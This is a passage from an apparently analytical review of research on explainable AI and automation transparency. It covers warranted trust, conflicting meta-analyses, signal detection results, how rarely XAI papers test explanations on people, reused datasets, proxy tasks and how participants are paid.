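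In some experiments, people who trusted an AI more did worse on the task. Across four results from two papers, Yu found an average correlation of −0.38 (−0.50 to −0.26) between trust and task performance. In one paper, Buçinca and colleagues found that people planning nutritious meals were more likely to follow the AI's incorrect predictions if they trusted it more. In the other, Leichtmann and colleagues found that people who trusted the AI more made more classification errors.

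These results don't show that trust generally makes people worse at their work. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to trust the AI, and those who were bad at the task may have trusted it more because they lacked confidence in their own judgement. The sign of the correlation also depends on how good the AI is, as the calculation above shows. Yu cites a study by Kong and colleagues in which employees who trusted AI more performed better at work.

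Trust is useful when it is warranted, meaning that people trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Atf and Lewis make a related distinction between enforcing trust, which means getting people to trust a system, and empowering people, which means giving them grounds for deciding whether it deserves their trust. Those grounds may lead them to reject it.

Average trust can't distinguish between these two aims. Imagine that researchers test two explanations, each with a reliable and an unreliable AI, and ask people to rate their trust from 1 to 7:

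| Condition | Reliable AI | Unreliable AI | Average trust | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Explanation A | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Explanation B | 5.0 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 1.4 |

Suppose explanation A raises trust by 0.6 points whether or not the AI is reliable, while explanation B leaves average trust unchanged but makes people much better at telling a reliable AI from an unreliable one. A meta-analysis of average trust would find a positive effect for A and none for B, even though B is clearly the better choice.

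To measure warranted trust, researchers can vary both the explanation and the AI's reliability, then fit the model

Trust = b₀ + b₁E + b₂R + b₃(E × R)

E is 1 if people see an explanation and 0 if they don't, and R is 1 if the AI is reliable and 0 if it isn't. The coefficient b₃ measures how much the explanation widens the gap in trust between the reliable and the unreliable AI. In the example, it is zero for A and 1.0 for B. Atf and Lewis's pooled correlation has no equivalent of b₃, so it can't show whether explanations empower people or merely make them more trusting. Yu's estimate for transparency has the same limitation.

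The same test applies to reliance. In a study by Jones and colleagues, people who received outcome feedback accepted far more answers from the consistently right model and far fewer from the consistently wrong one. Average acceptance barely changed, from 43% to 44%, so the average alone would not have shown the benefit.

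## Transparency of automation and operator performance

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have also tested whether people perform better when they can see an automated system's reasons. Their participants supervise drones, ships or power plants, usually in a simulator. These researchers use the term "transparency", which is broader than explanation. A transparent display shows a system's current goal, the reasons for it, and a prediction of what will happen next.

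In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) write that as automation becomes more reliable, its supervisors become less likely to notice when something goes wrong and to step in effectively. Transparency is meant to solve this problem. A display that shows the system's workings might help supervisors keep track of it without giving up the benefits of automation.

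### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments use a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army report. The model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which has three steps: noticing what is around you, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen. In the model, a display helps the operator apply the same three steps to an automated system, or "agent".

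Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, describes how Stowers and colleagues applied the model to a system that recommends which unmanned vehicles to send on a mission:

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's state, goals and proposed action | The recommended plan, which uses two vehicles called Hawk and Panther |
| 2 | Its reasoning | How much weight it gives to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage, with a note that Hawk is the fastest aircraft |
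| 3 | Predicted outcomes and uncertainty | How well each plan should do on those four criteria, with a note that Hawk should arrive first but that nobody knows how long the search will take |

Level 2 is the closest to an explanation in XAI. Higher-level displays normally include the information from lower levels, so the experiments compare displays with less information to displays with more.

Adding levels of transparency does not always help. In a similar task by Mercado and colleagues, showing the system's reasoning raised the share of correct recommendations that people accepted by 11 percentage points, to 87%. Also showing its uncertainty raised the share by only another 2 points. Bhaskara also describes experiments by Wright and colleagues in which further information made people's performance worse.

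### Three syntheses

| | Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) | Rajabiyazdi (2023) | Van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 81 | 46 eligible experiments, 10 pooled | 17 |
| What qualified | Studies that introduced transparency or increased its level | Randomised trials in uncertain situations where people are vulnerable | Peer-reviewed experiments from 2000 to January 2021 on safety-critical work, comparing levels of transparency |
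| Method | Meta-analysis | Meta-analysis | Narrative review |
| Performance | Far fewer errors | No clear average benefit | Mostly better, but unclear when people only monitor |

Van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 studies from 1,714 records. Some of the studies reported few or no statistics, so the reviewers grouped them all by what participants had to do instead of pooling the results.

In six studies, people accepted or rejected a system's proposals. Transparency generally helped them tell good proposals from bad ones, and no study found that it increased their mental workload. Its effect on speed was mixed. In five studies, people supervised a system and took over when necessary, and most results also favoured transparency. In the other six, people only monitored the system, so few of these studies measured performance.

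The review does not estimate how large these benefits were. It found no study in which transparency made decisions about proposals less accurate. However, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports that in a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at distinguishing correct from incorrect advice.

Sargent, Walters and Wickens do give effect sizes, and they are large. Short (2026) lists them in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a thesis that Wickens co-advised:

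| Effect of transparency on | Overall | Routine work | When the automation failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Reliance | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

If these are standardised mean differences, as seems likely, the reduction in errors is about eleven times Haag's estimate for the effect of explanations on accuracy. But it comes mostly from routine work. If the overall figure of −0.99 is a weighted average of the other two, results from automation failures, when a supervisor matters most, have only about 5% of the weight. People also relied much more on automation when it failed yet made fewer errors, which is odd unless the two figures come from different studies.

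Rajabiyazdi (2023) was much more sceptical in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. Thirty of the 46 eligible experiments measured task performance, but many papers left out data or reported them in an unusable form, and the main analysis pooled only ten studies. Rajabiyazdi concludes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that these studies do not show an average improvement in performance.

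### Why the two meta-analyses differ

With ten studies, a modest benefit could easily go undetected, but a benefit of 0.99 would be hard to miss. If the ten studies had averaged 0.99, the 95% confidence interval would have included zero only if their results had a standard deviation of at least about 1.4. The two meta-analyses therefore probably measured different things.

One difference between the two reviews is the size of the increase in transparency they studied. Rajabiyazdi presents in detail a comparison of displays that differ by one type of information, whereas Sargent and colleagues included any increase in transparency. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, going from the lowest to the highest level of transparency raised acceptance of correct advice by 13 points, but the second of the two steps added only 2. A meta-analysis of single steps would include some effects this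 small.

They also pooled different kinds of transparency. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe the forms that Sargent and colleagues identified, including showing the raw data behind the advice, giving a confidence rating and teaching people how the algorithm works. The paper also reports that the effect was large for accuracy but medium for speed. If some of Rajabiyazdi's ten studies measured speed, that could have lowered the average effect.

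The calculation of effect sizes may matter as well. In many transparency experiments, each person uses both displays. Researchers can then divide the average change by the standard deviation of people's scores or by the standard deviation of their individual changes, which is smaller when people who do well with one display also do well with the other:

d (changes) = d (scores) / √[2 × (1 − r)]

Here r is the correlation between people's scores with the two displays. If r is 0.8, dividing by the standard deviation of the changes makes the same benefit look 1.6 times as large. Rajabiyazdi accounted for each experiment's design when calculating effect sizes. If Sargent and colleagues did not, their figures are too high, though this alone would not turn a small effect into one of 0.99.

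Publication bias could have inflated either average. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed this bias or the quality of the studies when presenting the results. For now, the 81 studies are good evidence that some transparent displays help considerably, but 0.99 is not a safe estimate of a new display's effect.

### An experiment with uninhabited vehicles

The experiment by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft shows in more detail how transparency can help. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an automated aid that was right 75% of the time. The vehicles differed in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them. Each mission weighted these criteria differently, and conditions such as rain could change a vehicle's scores.

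Participants first had 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice missions without the aid. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and learned afterwards whether they and the aid had been right. They received course credit and could earn up to 30 Australian dollars for good performance.

Each participant did 100 missions with each of two displays, and the researchers varied which came first. The low-transparency display showed how much weight the aid gave each criterion. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each criterion, with bar graphs of the scores it had calculated and the conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had left out rain, for example, the graph had no rain symbol, so a careful participant could find its mistakes. On some missions the aid made mistakes but still gave the right advice, so participants could not simply reject its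 advice whenever they found a mistake.

The researchers analysed the results with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell good advice from bad from how willing they are to accept advice in general. If H is the share of correct advice that people accept and F the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Bias: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A more negative c means a stronger tendency to agree with the aid.

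Suppose 75% of a system's advice is correct. With one display, people accept 80% of the correct advice and 40% of the wrong advice. With another, they accept 86% of the correct advice and still 40% of the wrong advice. Sensitivity rises from 1.10 to 1.33, and bias shifts further toward accepting advice, from −0.29 to −0.41. Accuracy rises from 75% to 79.5%, entirely because people accept more of the correct advice.

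The experiment produced this pattern:

| Effect of higher transparency | Without confidence ratings (d) | With confidence ratings (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting correct advice | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Sensitivity | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Tendency to agree with the aid | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Speed of correct decisions | 0.42 | Not significant (p = 0.08) |
| Reduction in perceived workload | 0.16 | 0.20 |

How often people rejected wrong advice did not change significantly. The published test (F below 1) implies that the average change in the sample was less than 0.09 standard deviations of people's individual changes, and that a true change of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation is unlikely. Overreliance therefore stayed much the same, even though the display contained the evidence of each mistake. Participants seem to have used the display mainly to confirm good advice.

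Even so, this is better evidence of improved judgement than most XAI results on reliance. If the display had only made people more willing to accept advice, they would have accepted more wrong advice too, and their sensitivity would not have risen.

About half of the participants also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% or 60%. These ratings had no overall benefit. When the aid was somewhat confident, people rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its correct advice.

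Later experiments on the same task had mixed results. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, higher transparency again improved accuracy and sped up decisions. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) found faster decisions but no gain in accuracy. When participants could choose, they asked for the more transparent display on only 41% of missions. The combined data from the group's experiments still showed greater accuracy with higher transparency.

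### Differences from XAI experiments

Most participants were not trained operators, so operator training is unlikely to explain the more favourable results. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 studies they reviewed used people without expertise in the task, mostly students or local residents. Only four used people they classed as experts, and in two of those the experts were ordinary car drivers.

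The experiments with real operators suggest that display design also matters. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster and noticed more problems when information about the automation appeared next to the equipment it controlled. In a third experiment, separate screens showing the activities of a system that ran the whole plant did not improve overall performance, and operators noticed fewer problems. But the type of automation changed along with the display, so either could explain the different results.

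Practice may also explain why the students in the vehicle experiment made better use of correct advice. They saw about 25 wrong recommendations with each display and received feedback on all of them, whereas a typical XAI experiment has 30 cases and no feedback. Berger and colleagues suggest that feedback teaches people when to distrust an explanation. The students had feedback, explanations and many errors to learn from, but they still did not reject more wrong advice with the more transparent display. However, everyone received feedback, so the experiment can't show what difference it made.

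A transparent display may also do part of the task. The bar graphs in the vehicle experiment adjusted each score for the weather, a calculation that participants otherwise had to do themselves. Such a display could improve decisions even without a recommendation, whereas highlighting words in a hotel review leaves much more of the work to the reader. *Deciphering automation transparency* notes that earlier work had combined the extra information with recommendations, and it reports an experiment designed to separate the two.

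The most important difference may be that researchers usually know exactly how the automation in these experiments works, so they can build a display that shows the calculation behind each recommendation, including any mistake in it. An XAI method that explains a trained model after the fact gives only a partial account of a much more complex calculation, and a saliency map can look the same whether the model is right or wrong. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which easily checked explanations reduced overreliance, also used a simulated AI, so they don't show whether explanations of trained models can do the same.

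Rajabiyazdi tested explanations of a real machine-learning model on a maintenance task. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with the help of the model's feature weights, its decision rules or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that the explanations improved performance, reliance or trust. Each student worked in every experimental condition, which makes effects easier to detect, but with 24 participants the experiment could still have missed a modest benefit.

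In ship-navigation experiments by Pharmer and colleagues, students followed an aid's advice more often and steered more safely when they knew which factors it considered. But this result comes from comparing two experiments whose aids used different algorithms. In the second experiment, the researchers directly compared advice with and without confidence ratings, and the ratings did not help.

No study seems to have directly tested whether explanations help more when a system follows known logic than when it uses a trained model. Researchers could give people the same task and equally accurate advice from either a simple published formula or a trained model, and show half of each group the reasons for the advice. If the reasons helped only with the formula, the more favourable results in human factors research would be weak evidence that explanations of modern AI help.

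## What reviews show about the design of explanation studies

The human factors experiments all tested displays on people, but many XAI papers propose a new way to generate explanations without showing the explanations to anyone outside the research team. Several reviews have counted how often researchers test explanations on people and recorded which tasks, participants and measures they choose.

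### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) spent three months refining a Scopus search with a librarian. They found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mention explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human evaluation", "user feedback" or "end-user interview". They removed 16 as off topic and read the other 237, of which 128 reported tests of their method on people, or 0.7% of the original 18,254.

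The review counted any experiment with people as validation, but not comparisons with human-labelled data or claims that a method was explainable by design. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts as participants. Many provide little evidence that explanations help, because they asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously flawed alternative.

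However, 0.7% is almost certainly too low an estimate of how many papers include a human test. The search phrases did not include "user study" or "participants", so the search would have missed an abstract reporting "a user study with 200 participants". Haag alone found 235 papers that tested explanations on people, nearly twice as many. Suh and colleagues also didn't check a sample of the 18,001 papers that lacked their search phrases. If just 5% of those contained a human test, the total would be about 1,030 papers, or 5.6%.

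They acknowledge that the search may be very inaccurate, but point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. They also cite a review by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about one in five of which evaluated explanations with users. The share depends heavily on which papers count as XAI research, but it is a small minority in all of these estimates.

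The other half of their result does not need this correction. Of the 237 papers that used a phrase about human testing, 109 (46%) contained no human test. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem. Of the 274 healthcare papers that passed a screening of titles and abstracts for user studies of explanations, full reading showed that 84 had no evaluation with users and another 39 had not evaluated the explanation. Only 82 papers met all the review's criteria.

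### Tasks and explanation types

The most detailed map of tasks comes from Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. They looked for experiments on AI-assisted decisions in the proceedings of leading conferences from 2018 to 2021, and followed citations from there. Their abstract gives the total as over 100 papers and their methods section as over 80. Their list of tasks cites 73, some of them under several headings:

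| Area | Papers | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and business | 15 | Predicting income, loan repayment or house prices |
| Leisure | 13 | Recommending music, playing quiz games |
| Law and public services | 12 | Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend |
| Invented scenarios | 9 | Choosing medicine for aliens |
| Medicine | 8 | Diagnosing disease, searching for similar cancer images |
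| Education | 7 | Predicting grades or dropout |
| Jobs and workplaces | 6 | Guessing a profession from a biography |
| General AI benchmarks | 6 | Recognising objects, judging the tone of a review |
| Other | 12 | Spotting fake hotel reviews, estimating a meal's nutrients |

Just under half of the studies listed by Lai and colleagues (34 of 73) concern high-stakes areas such as justice, medicine, finance and education, although they write that most do. The 34 even include tasks such as choosing the better of two marketing emails.

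Lai and colleagues searched conferences on language processing but not general AI conferences such as NeurIPS, partly because of their own expertise, so text tasks are probably overrepresented in their review. They also didn't search medical journals, which may be one reason they found only eight papers on medicine, while the healthcare review found 82.

Feature attribution is by far the most common explanation type, both in this review and in Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, which covers 97 papers from nine computing conferences over five years:

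| Explanation type | Lai and colleagues (papers) | Rong and colleagues (papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 31 | 35 |
| Example-based | 11 | 7 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 4 |

The AI systems studied were often simpler than the rationale for XAI would suggest. In the review by Lai and colleagues, 36 papers used traditional models such as linear regression or decision trees, 20 used deep learning and 11 had researchers make up the AI's answers. In 16 papers, the feature attributions came straight from the model's own coefficients, so they were exact rather than approximate. In many XAI experiments, then, the researchers knew exactly how the system worked, just as the designers of transparent automation do. This makes the designers' knowledge a less likely reason for the better results with transparent automation.

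### Participants and study designs

Lai and colleagues found that many tasks require expertise but that experts seldom take part in the studies. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI*, a 2024 review, suggests why. It found that 69% of studies tested a general idea about explanations, 24% developed evaluation methods and only 7% focused on a particular application. A researcher testing whether examples work better than highlighted words doesn't necessarily need doctors, and online participants are cheaper. Many of the papers also didn't specify who the explanations were for. A study of explanations for loan decisions, for example, might not make clear whether they were meant for bank staff or applicants.

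Even in healthcare, some researchers test explanations on people who lack the relevant knowledge, for example by asking people without medical training to evaluate a system that predicts breast cancer. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues excluded 18 papers for this reason.

According to Rong and colleagues, just over 55% of the studies put each participant in a single condition, about 30% put every participant through all conditions, and about 15% combined the two designs. Studies with one condition per person usually had at least 30 participants and sometimes more than 1,000. When researchers needed experts, they more often put every participant through all conditions, the design that Haag excluded. One such study had 14 medical professionals and another had five radiologists.

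Researchers may also select participants by how well they understand explanations. *CoAX* (2026), an experiment on how people interpret feature attributions, included 335 people and excluded another 165 who failed a comprehension test. Such a test makes sense for studying how people reason with an explanation, but it would exaggerate the benefit for ordinary users if a third of them could not understand the explanation.

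### What researchers measure

Only about a fifth of the papers reviewed by Rong and colleagues measured how well people performed a task with the AI's help:

| Outcome | Papers (of 97) |
|---|---|
| Trust | 31 |
| Understanding of the AI, tested | 25 |
| Ease of use and related ratings | 21 |
| Performance with the AI | 20 |
| Understanding of the AI, as people rated it themselves | 22 |
| Detecting unfairness, bias or errors | 15 |
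| Satisfaction | 10 |
| Helpfulness | 8 |
| Workload | 5 |

Many papers measured several outcomes. Forty of the 97 tested people's understanding or measured their performance. The other 57 did neither, although some recorded other behaviour, such as how many faults people found in a model or how often they agreed with it.

A test of understanding usually asks people to predict the AI's output, so it doesn't show whether they would make better decisions. Self-rated understanding is an even weaker measure. Rong and colleagues conclude that explanations are effective at making people feel they understand a model, but that tests of actual understanding give mixed results. Only nine papers measured both self-rated and tested understanding, which is necessary to see directly whether an explanation creates a false sense of understanding.

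The outcome a study measures therefore affects how successful explanations appear. A developer who read only the studies of perceived understanding would conclude that explanations work well, even though they improve accuracy only slightly on average.

Ratings are also hard to compare. Several papers in the review measured trust with a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation", and others used their own questionnaires. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, note a lack of validated measures for judging explanations from the user's point of view. Without such measures, we can't assume that a half-point gain means the same thing on two teams' scales.

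### Predicting income from a public table

Tasks based on the Adult Income dataset are typical of many of these experiments. The dataset contains US census records from 1994, with details such as age, education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours. Participants read one record at a time and judge whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Lai and colleagues call this threshold outdated and somewhat arbitrary. Adjusted for inflation, it would now be over $100,000, so participants who aren't told the year and judge by current salaries will overestimate how many people earned more than $50,000.

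Participants are unlikely to have useful information that the model lacks. They see the same facts as the model, which has learned from thousands of other records how those facts relate to income. It has also learned the kind of general knowledge people could draw on, for instance that surgeons earn more than cleaners. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, the AI was about 20 points more accurate than unaided people.

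People who make real decisions often have information that the AI lacks. Suppose an AI recommends rejecting a loan application and gives a year without earnings as the main reason. A loan officer who knows that the applicant spent that year on parental leave can see that this is a poor reason and overrule the AI. Without the explanation, the officer would not know that the gap in earnings had mattered. Helping people catch such mistakes may be one of the most useful things an explanation can do, but an experiment can't detect this benefit if participants have only the information given to the model.

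Researchers can build such an advantage into an experiment. *Editable XAI* (2026) split the data for each task in two, using one part to teach participants some background rules and the other to train the AI, so each side knew something the other did not. But participants had to estimate the AI's predictions as well as work with its rules, so the study was not a straightforward test of whether explanations improve decisions.

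The income task is also what Lai and colleagues call a "discovery" task, in which the truth depends on events in the world and not on human judgement. Other examples are predicting reoffending and spotting fake reviews. Most of the experiments use tasks like these because people need more help with them than with recognising a horse in a photograph. But in these tasks, people can't easily tell whether a surprising pattern in an explanation is real or a coincidence in the data.

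### What participants need to know

Participants may also lack basic facts about the task. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, for example because they relied too much on the AI. Only 10 of those 39 studies gave participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition.

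Hullman and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants know that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy and that they lose 50 cents for each mistake, but not how common delays are. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time both for flights that will be late and for flights that won't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flight it flags will really be late is

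P(late | flagged) = 0.8 × b / [0.8 × b + 0.2 × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of all flights that are late. If half of them are late, the warning is right 80% of the time and people should follow it. If one in ten is late, it is right only 31% of the time and they should book anyway. Without knowing b, a participant who follows a false warning hasn't necessarily relied on the AI too much.

The same difficulty can arise with census records. About a quarter of the people in the Adult Income data earned more than $50,000, but Alufaisan and colleagues chose cases so that half did. Participants who knew how common high incomes were would at first have expected too few high earners among the cases, although practice cases and outcome feedback gave them a chance to adjust.

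Despite this criticism, the randomised comparisons that Haag pooled can show whether explanations helped, even when participants knew little about the task. Hullman and colleagues make the same point about comparing people with and without an AI. But missing information makes it harder to say why an explanation failed, because participants might have misread it, or understood it but lacked the facts to act on it.

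### How reused datasets narrow an average

Lai and colleagues think researchers choose many tasks because data are available. Experiments often use the dataset from the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of bias in COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending. Eleven of the 73 papers in Lai and colleagues' list of tasks concern reoffending or bail. Researchers studied hiring much less, despite public concern about AI in recruitment, because suitable data were scarce.

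Studies still commonly reuse datasets. *CoAX* used Adult Income along with public data on wine quality and forest cover, and *Editable XAI* describes Adult Income as a widely used testbed.

Reusing a dataset saves effort and makes it easier to compare results from studies that test different explanations on the same task. But these studies often also differ in the exact question they ask participants. In studies of reoffending, some participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years, some predicted only violent crime, and some gave the probability, in steps of 10%, that a defendant would commit a crime or miss a court date.

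When studies reuse the same tasks, their pooled results are harder to generalize. Schemmer and colleagues compared AI support with and without explanations, and three tasks (judging toxic comments, predicting income and predicting reoffending) carried about two-thirds of the weight in their average. That average is therefore much better evidence about those tasks than about explanations in general.

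More experiments on the same tasks don't solve this problem. Suppose the true benefit of explanations varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, and results on any one task vary around that task's average with a standard deviation of 0.15, including sampling error. If k experiments are spread evenly over m tasks, the standard error of the overall average is

SE = √(0.2² / m + 0.15² / k)

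The standard error is 0.046 for 30 experiments on 30 different tasks, but 0.094 for 30 experiments on only five tasks. Adding more experiments on the same five tasks could not bring it below 0.089. An analysis that treated the 30 results from five tasks as independent could produce a confidence interval half as wide as it should be.

Even this calculation assumes that researchers pick tasks at random from all those where people might use AI, but they pick tasks with public data, known correct answers and little need for training. The decisions hospitals and employers make often have none of these features, so they can learn little about those decisions from a narrow interval around the average for the tasks studied.

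### Studies of language-model explanations

The reviews contain little about explanations written by large language models. Lai and colleagues list only four papers with explanations in ordinary language, all from before ChatGPT, and human experts wrote the explanations in one of them. The healthcare review is more recent, but its search ended in May 2024. Explanations in older studies also tended to be static, whereas people can ask a chatbot follow-up questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier reviews in which most explanations were not interactive.

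Newer studies are starting to fill the gap, but several still rely on ratings, as older studies did. In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) asked 326 people to rate a language model's explanations of recommendations. The ratings covered transparency, effectiveness, persuasion, trust and satisfaction. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) measured how well 128 people thought they understood charts about an AI and how much they trusted the charts. Only 75 passed all three checks of attention and honesty, but the main analysis included everyone, as the researchers had planned.

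In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people compared two kinds of explanation for the task of identifying fake reviews, written explanations from a language model and highlighted words. They preferred the written explanations on all six qualities they rated, by 0.66 to 1.29 standard deviations. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, about 90% of people found the written explanations easier to understand. Even a preference this large doesn't mean that the written explanations made people better at spotting fake reviews.

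Other studies test people's understanding instead of asking them about it. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 volunteers, all students and mostly frequent users of language models, tried to predict a model's answers. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025), people spent up to 15 minutes learning about a topic from a chatbot and completed questionnaires on their understanding before and after. That experiment tests how well a model can teach a subject, not whether it can explain its own advice.

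Marusich and colleagues did compare people's accuracy with and without a language model's explanations, but one of their two tasks was predicting income.

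## Substitute tasks, low stakes and payment

An experiment on AI advice can use realistic data and still differ from the real decision it is meant to study. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether explanations would help its radiologists find tumours. Researchers might give participants a proxy task, such as predicting the AI's answer instead of making a diagnosis. They might ask for diagnoses but use old scans, so missing a tumour harms nobody. They might also pay everyone the same fee, so a careful participant earns no more than someone who clicks at random.

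### Predicting the AI's answer

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision itself in two online experiments. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that was right about 18 of them. In the proxy experiment, participants saw a meal's true fat content and an explanation, then predicted whether the AI would estimate the fat content to be above a certain percentage. In the decision experiment, they judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice.

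Everyone who received explanations saw two types, each for 12 meals. The example-based explanations showed four meals that the AI had classed as similar. The rule-based ones listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. After excluding people who failed simple attention questions, the researchers had 183 participants in the proxy experiment and 102 in the decision experiment. Of those 102, 18 worked unaided, 19 had AI support without explanations and 65 had AI support with explanations.

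| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: rules | Deciding: examples | Deciding: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Participants who trusted this type more (%) | 58 | 42 | 35 | 65 |
| Participants who preferred this type (%) | 62 | 38 | 37 | 63 |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (%) | 40 | 41 | 63 | 48 |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the examples, while people who made the decision trusted and preferred the rules. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, because the published tests imply that the swing in trust was more than three standard errors. But it may not be due to the task alone. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, they paid $2 for the proxy task and $5 for the decision, and only the proxy group saw the true fat content.

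The proxy task was less misleading about accuracy. Like the decision task, it showed no overall difference between the two explanation types. But it did not reveal that examples helped people catch the AI's errors. That benefit hardly affected overall accuracy, because each person saw only three wrong recommendations with each explanation type.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people pay more attention to explanations when predicting an AI's answer, which requires studying its reasons, than when judging a meal, where they can ignore them. A follow-up study supports this idea. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention, but graduate students may also have different preferences from crowdworkers.

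The significant gain in accuracy from explanations in the decision experiment (p = 0.02) is less certain than it seems, because the published test treats 2,016 answers from 84 people as if each came from a different person. Schemmer and colleagues counted people instead of answers, and their interval for the benefit just includes zero. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results, which makes a chance result less likely, but they presumably used the same kind of test.

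Predicting an AI's answers is a reasonable test for some jobs. For example, an engineer looking for faults in a loan model needs to know what it will do with unusual applications.

### What counts as a mistake

Even when participants make the real decision, researchers can misjudge how well they did, because a good decision can turn out badly. If an AI is right 80% of the time and participants have no way to tell which answers are wrong, they maximize their expected score by following it every time. But they will then follow every wrong answer too, so their measured overreliance will be 100%.

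Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, an earlier version of their paper on underspecified experiments, set out what participants need to know before researchers can call their decisions flawed:

- which answers they can give and which outcomes are possible;
- how likely each outcome is in the case in front of them, or enough information to work this out;
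- how the researchers will score each combination of answer and outcome.

Only seven of the 39 studies that they checked met this standard in every condition, and four papers were too vague to tell.

Scoring matters because the best answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Hullman and colleagues give an example in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be late:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
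|---|---|---|
| Book | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Don't book | −$0.50 | +$0.80 |

If the chance of a delay is 40%, booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents. A participant who wants to earn the most should turn down any flight with more than about a 36% chance of delay, even though most flights with a 40% chance of delay will be on time. If the researchers measure only how often people predicted delays correctly, they will count many of these sensible refusals as errors.

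This kind of mismatch is common. Only seven of the 39 studies consistently scored answers the same way for payment and for analysis, while 25 did not. At least 14 of the studies paid a flat fee, which always creates a mismatch because participants earn the same amount whatever they answer.

### How researchers pay participants

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed payment in 97 papers from before December 2023 in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Many of the papers tested something other than explanations.

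| What the paper mentions | Papers (of 97) |
|---|---|
| Base pay | 83 |
| A bonus | 52 |
| Both base pay and a bonus | 47 |
| Nothing about payment | 8 |
| How payment may have affected the results | 12 |
| How researchers explained the payment to participants | 5 |

Participants could earn money for good decisions in at most 54% of the papers. The true share is lower, because some bonuses rewarded people for finishing an optional survey, and others depended partly on luck. The review describes performance bonuses as the most common kind but doesn't count how many bonuses depended on accuracy. It reports 41 papers with base pay and no bonus, but its other counts imply 36.

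Payments varied widely. One team paid $2.50 plus 5 cents for each correct answer, and another paid a bonus of 50 pence for each correct answer. A third paid $1, plus a $5 bonus to anyone who got more than 65% right. A few teams also deducted money for wrong answers, for example, paying 5 cents for a correct answer and deducting 2 cents for an error. Researchers rarely explained how they chose these amounts.

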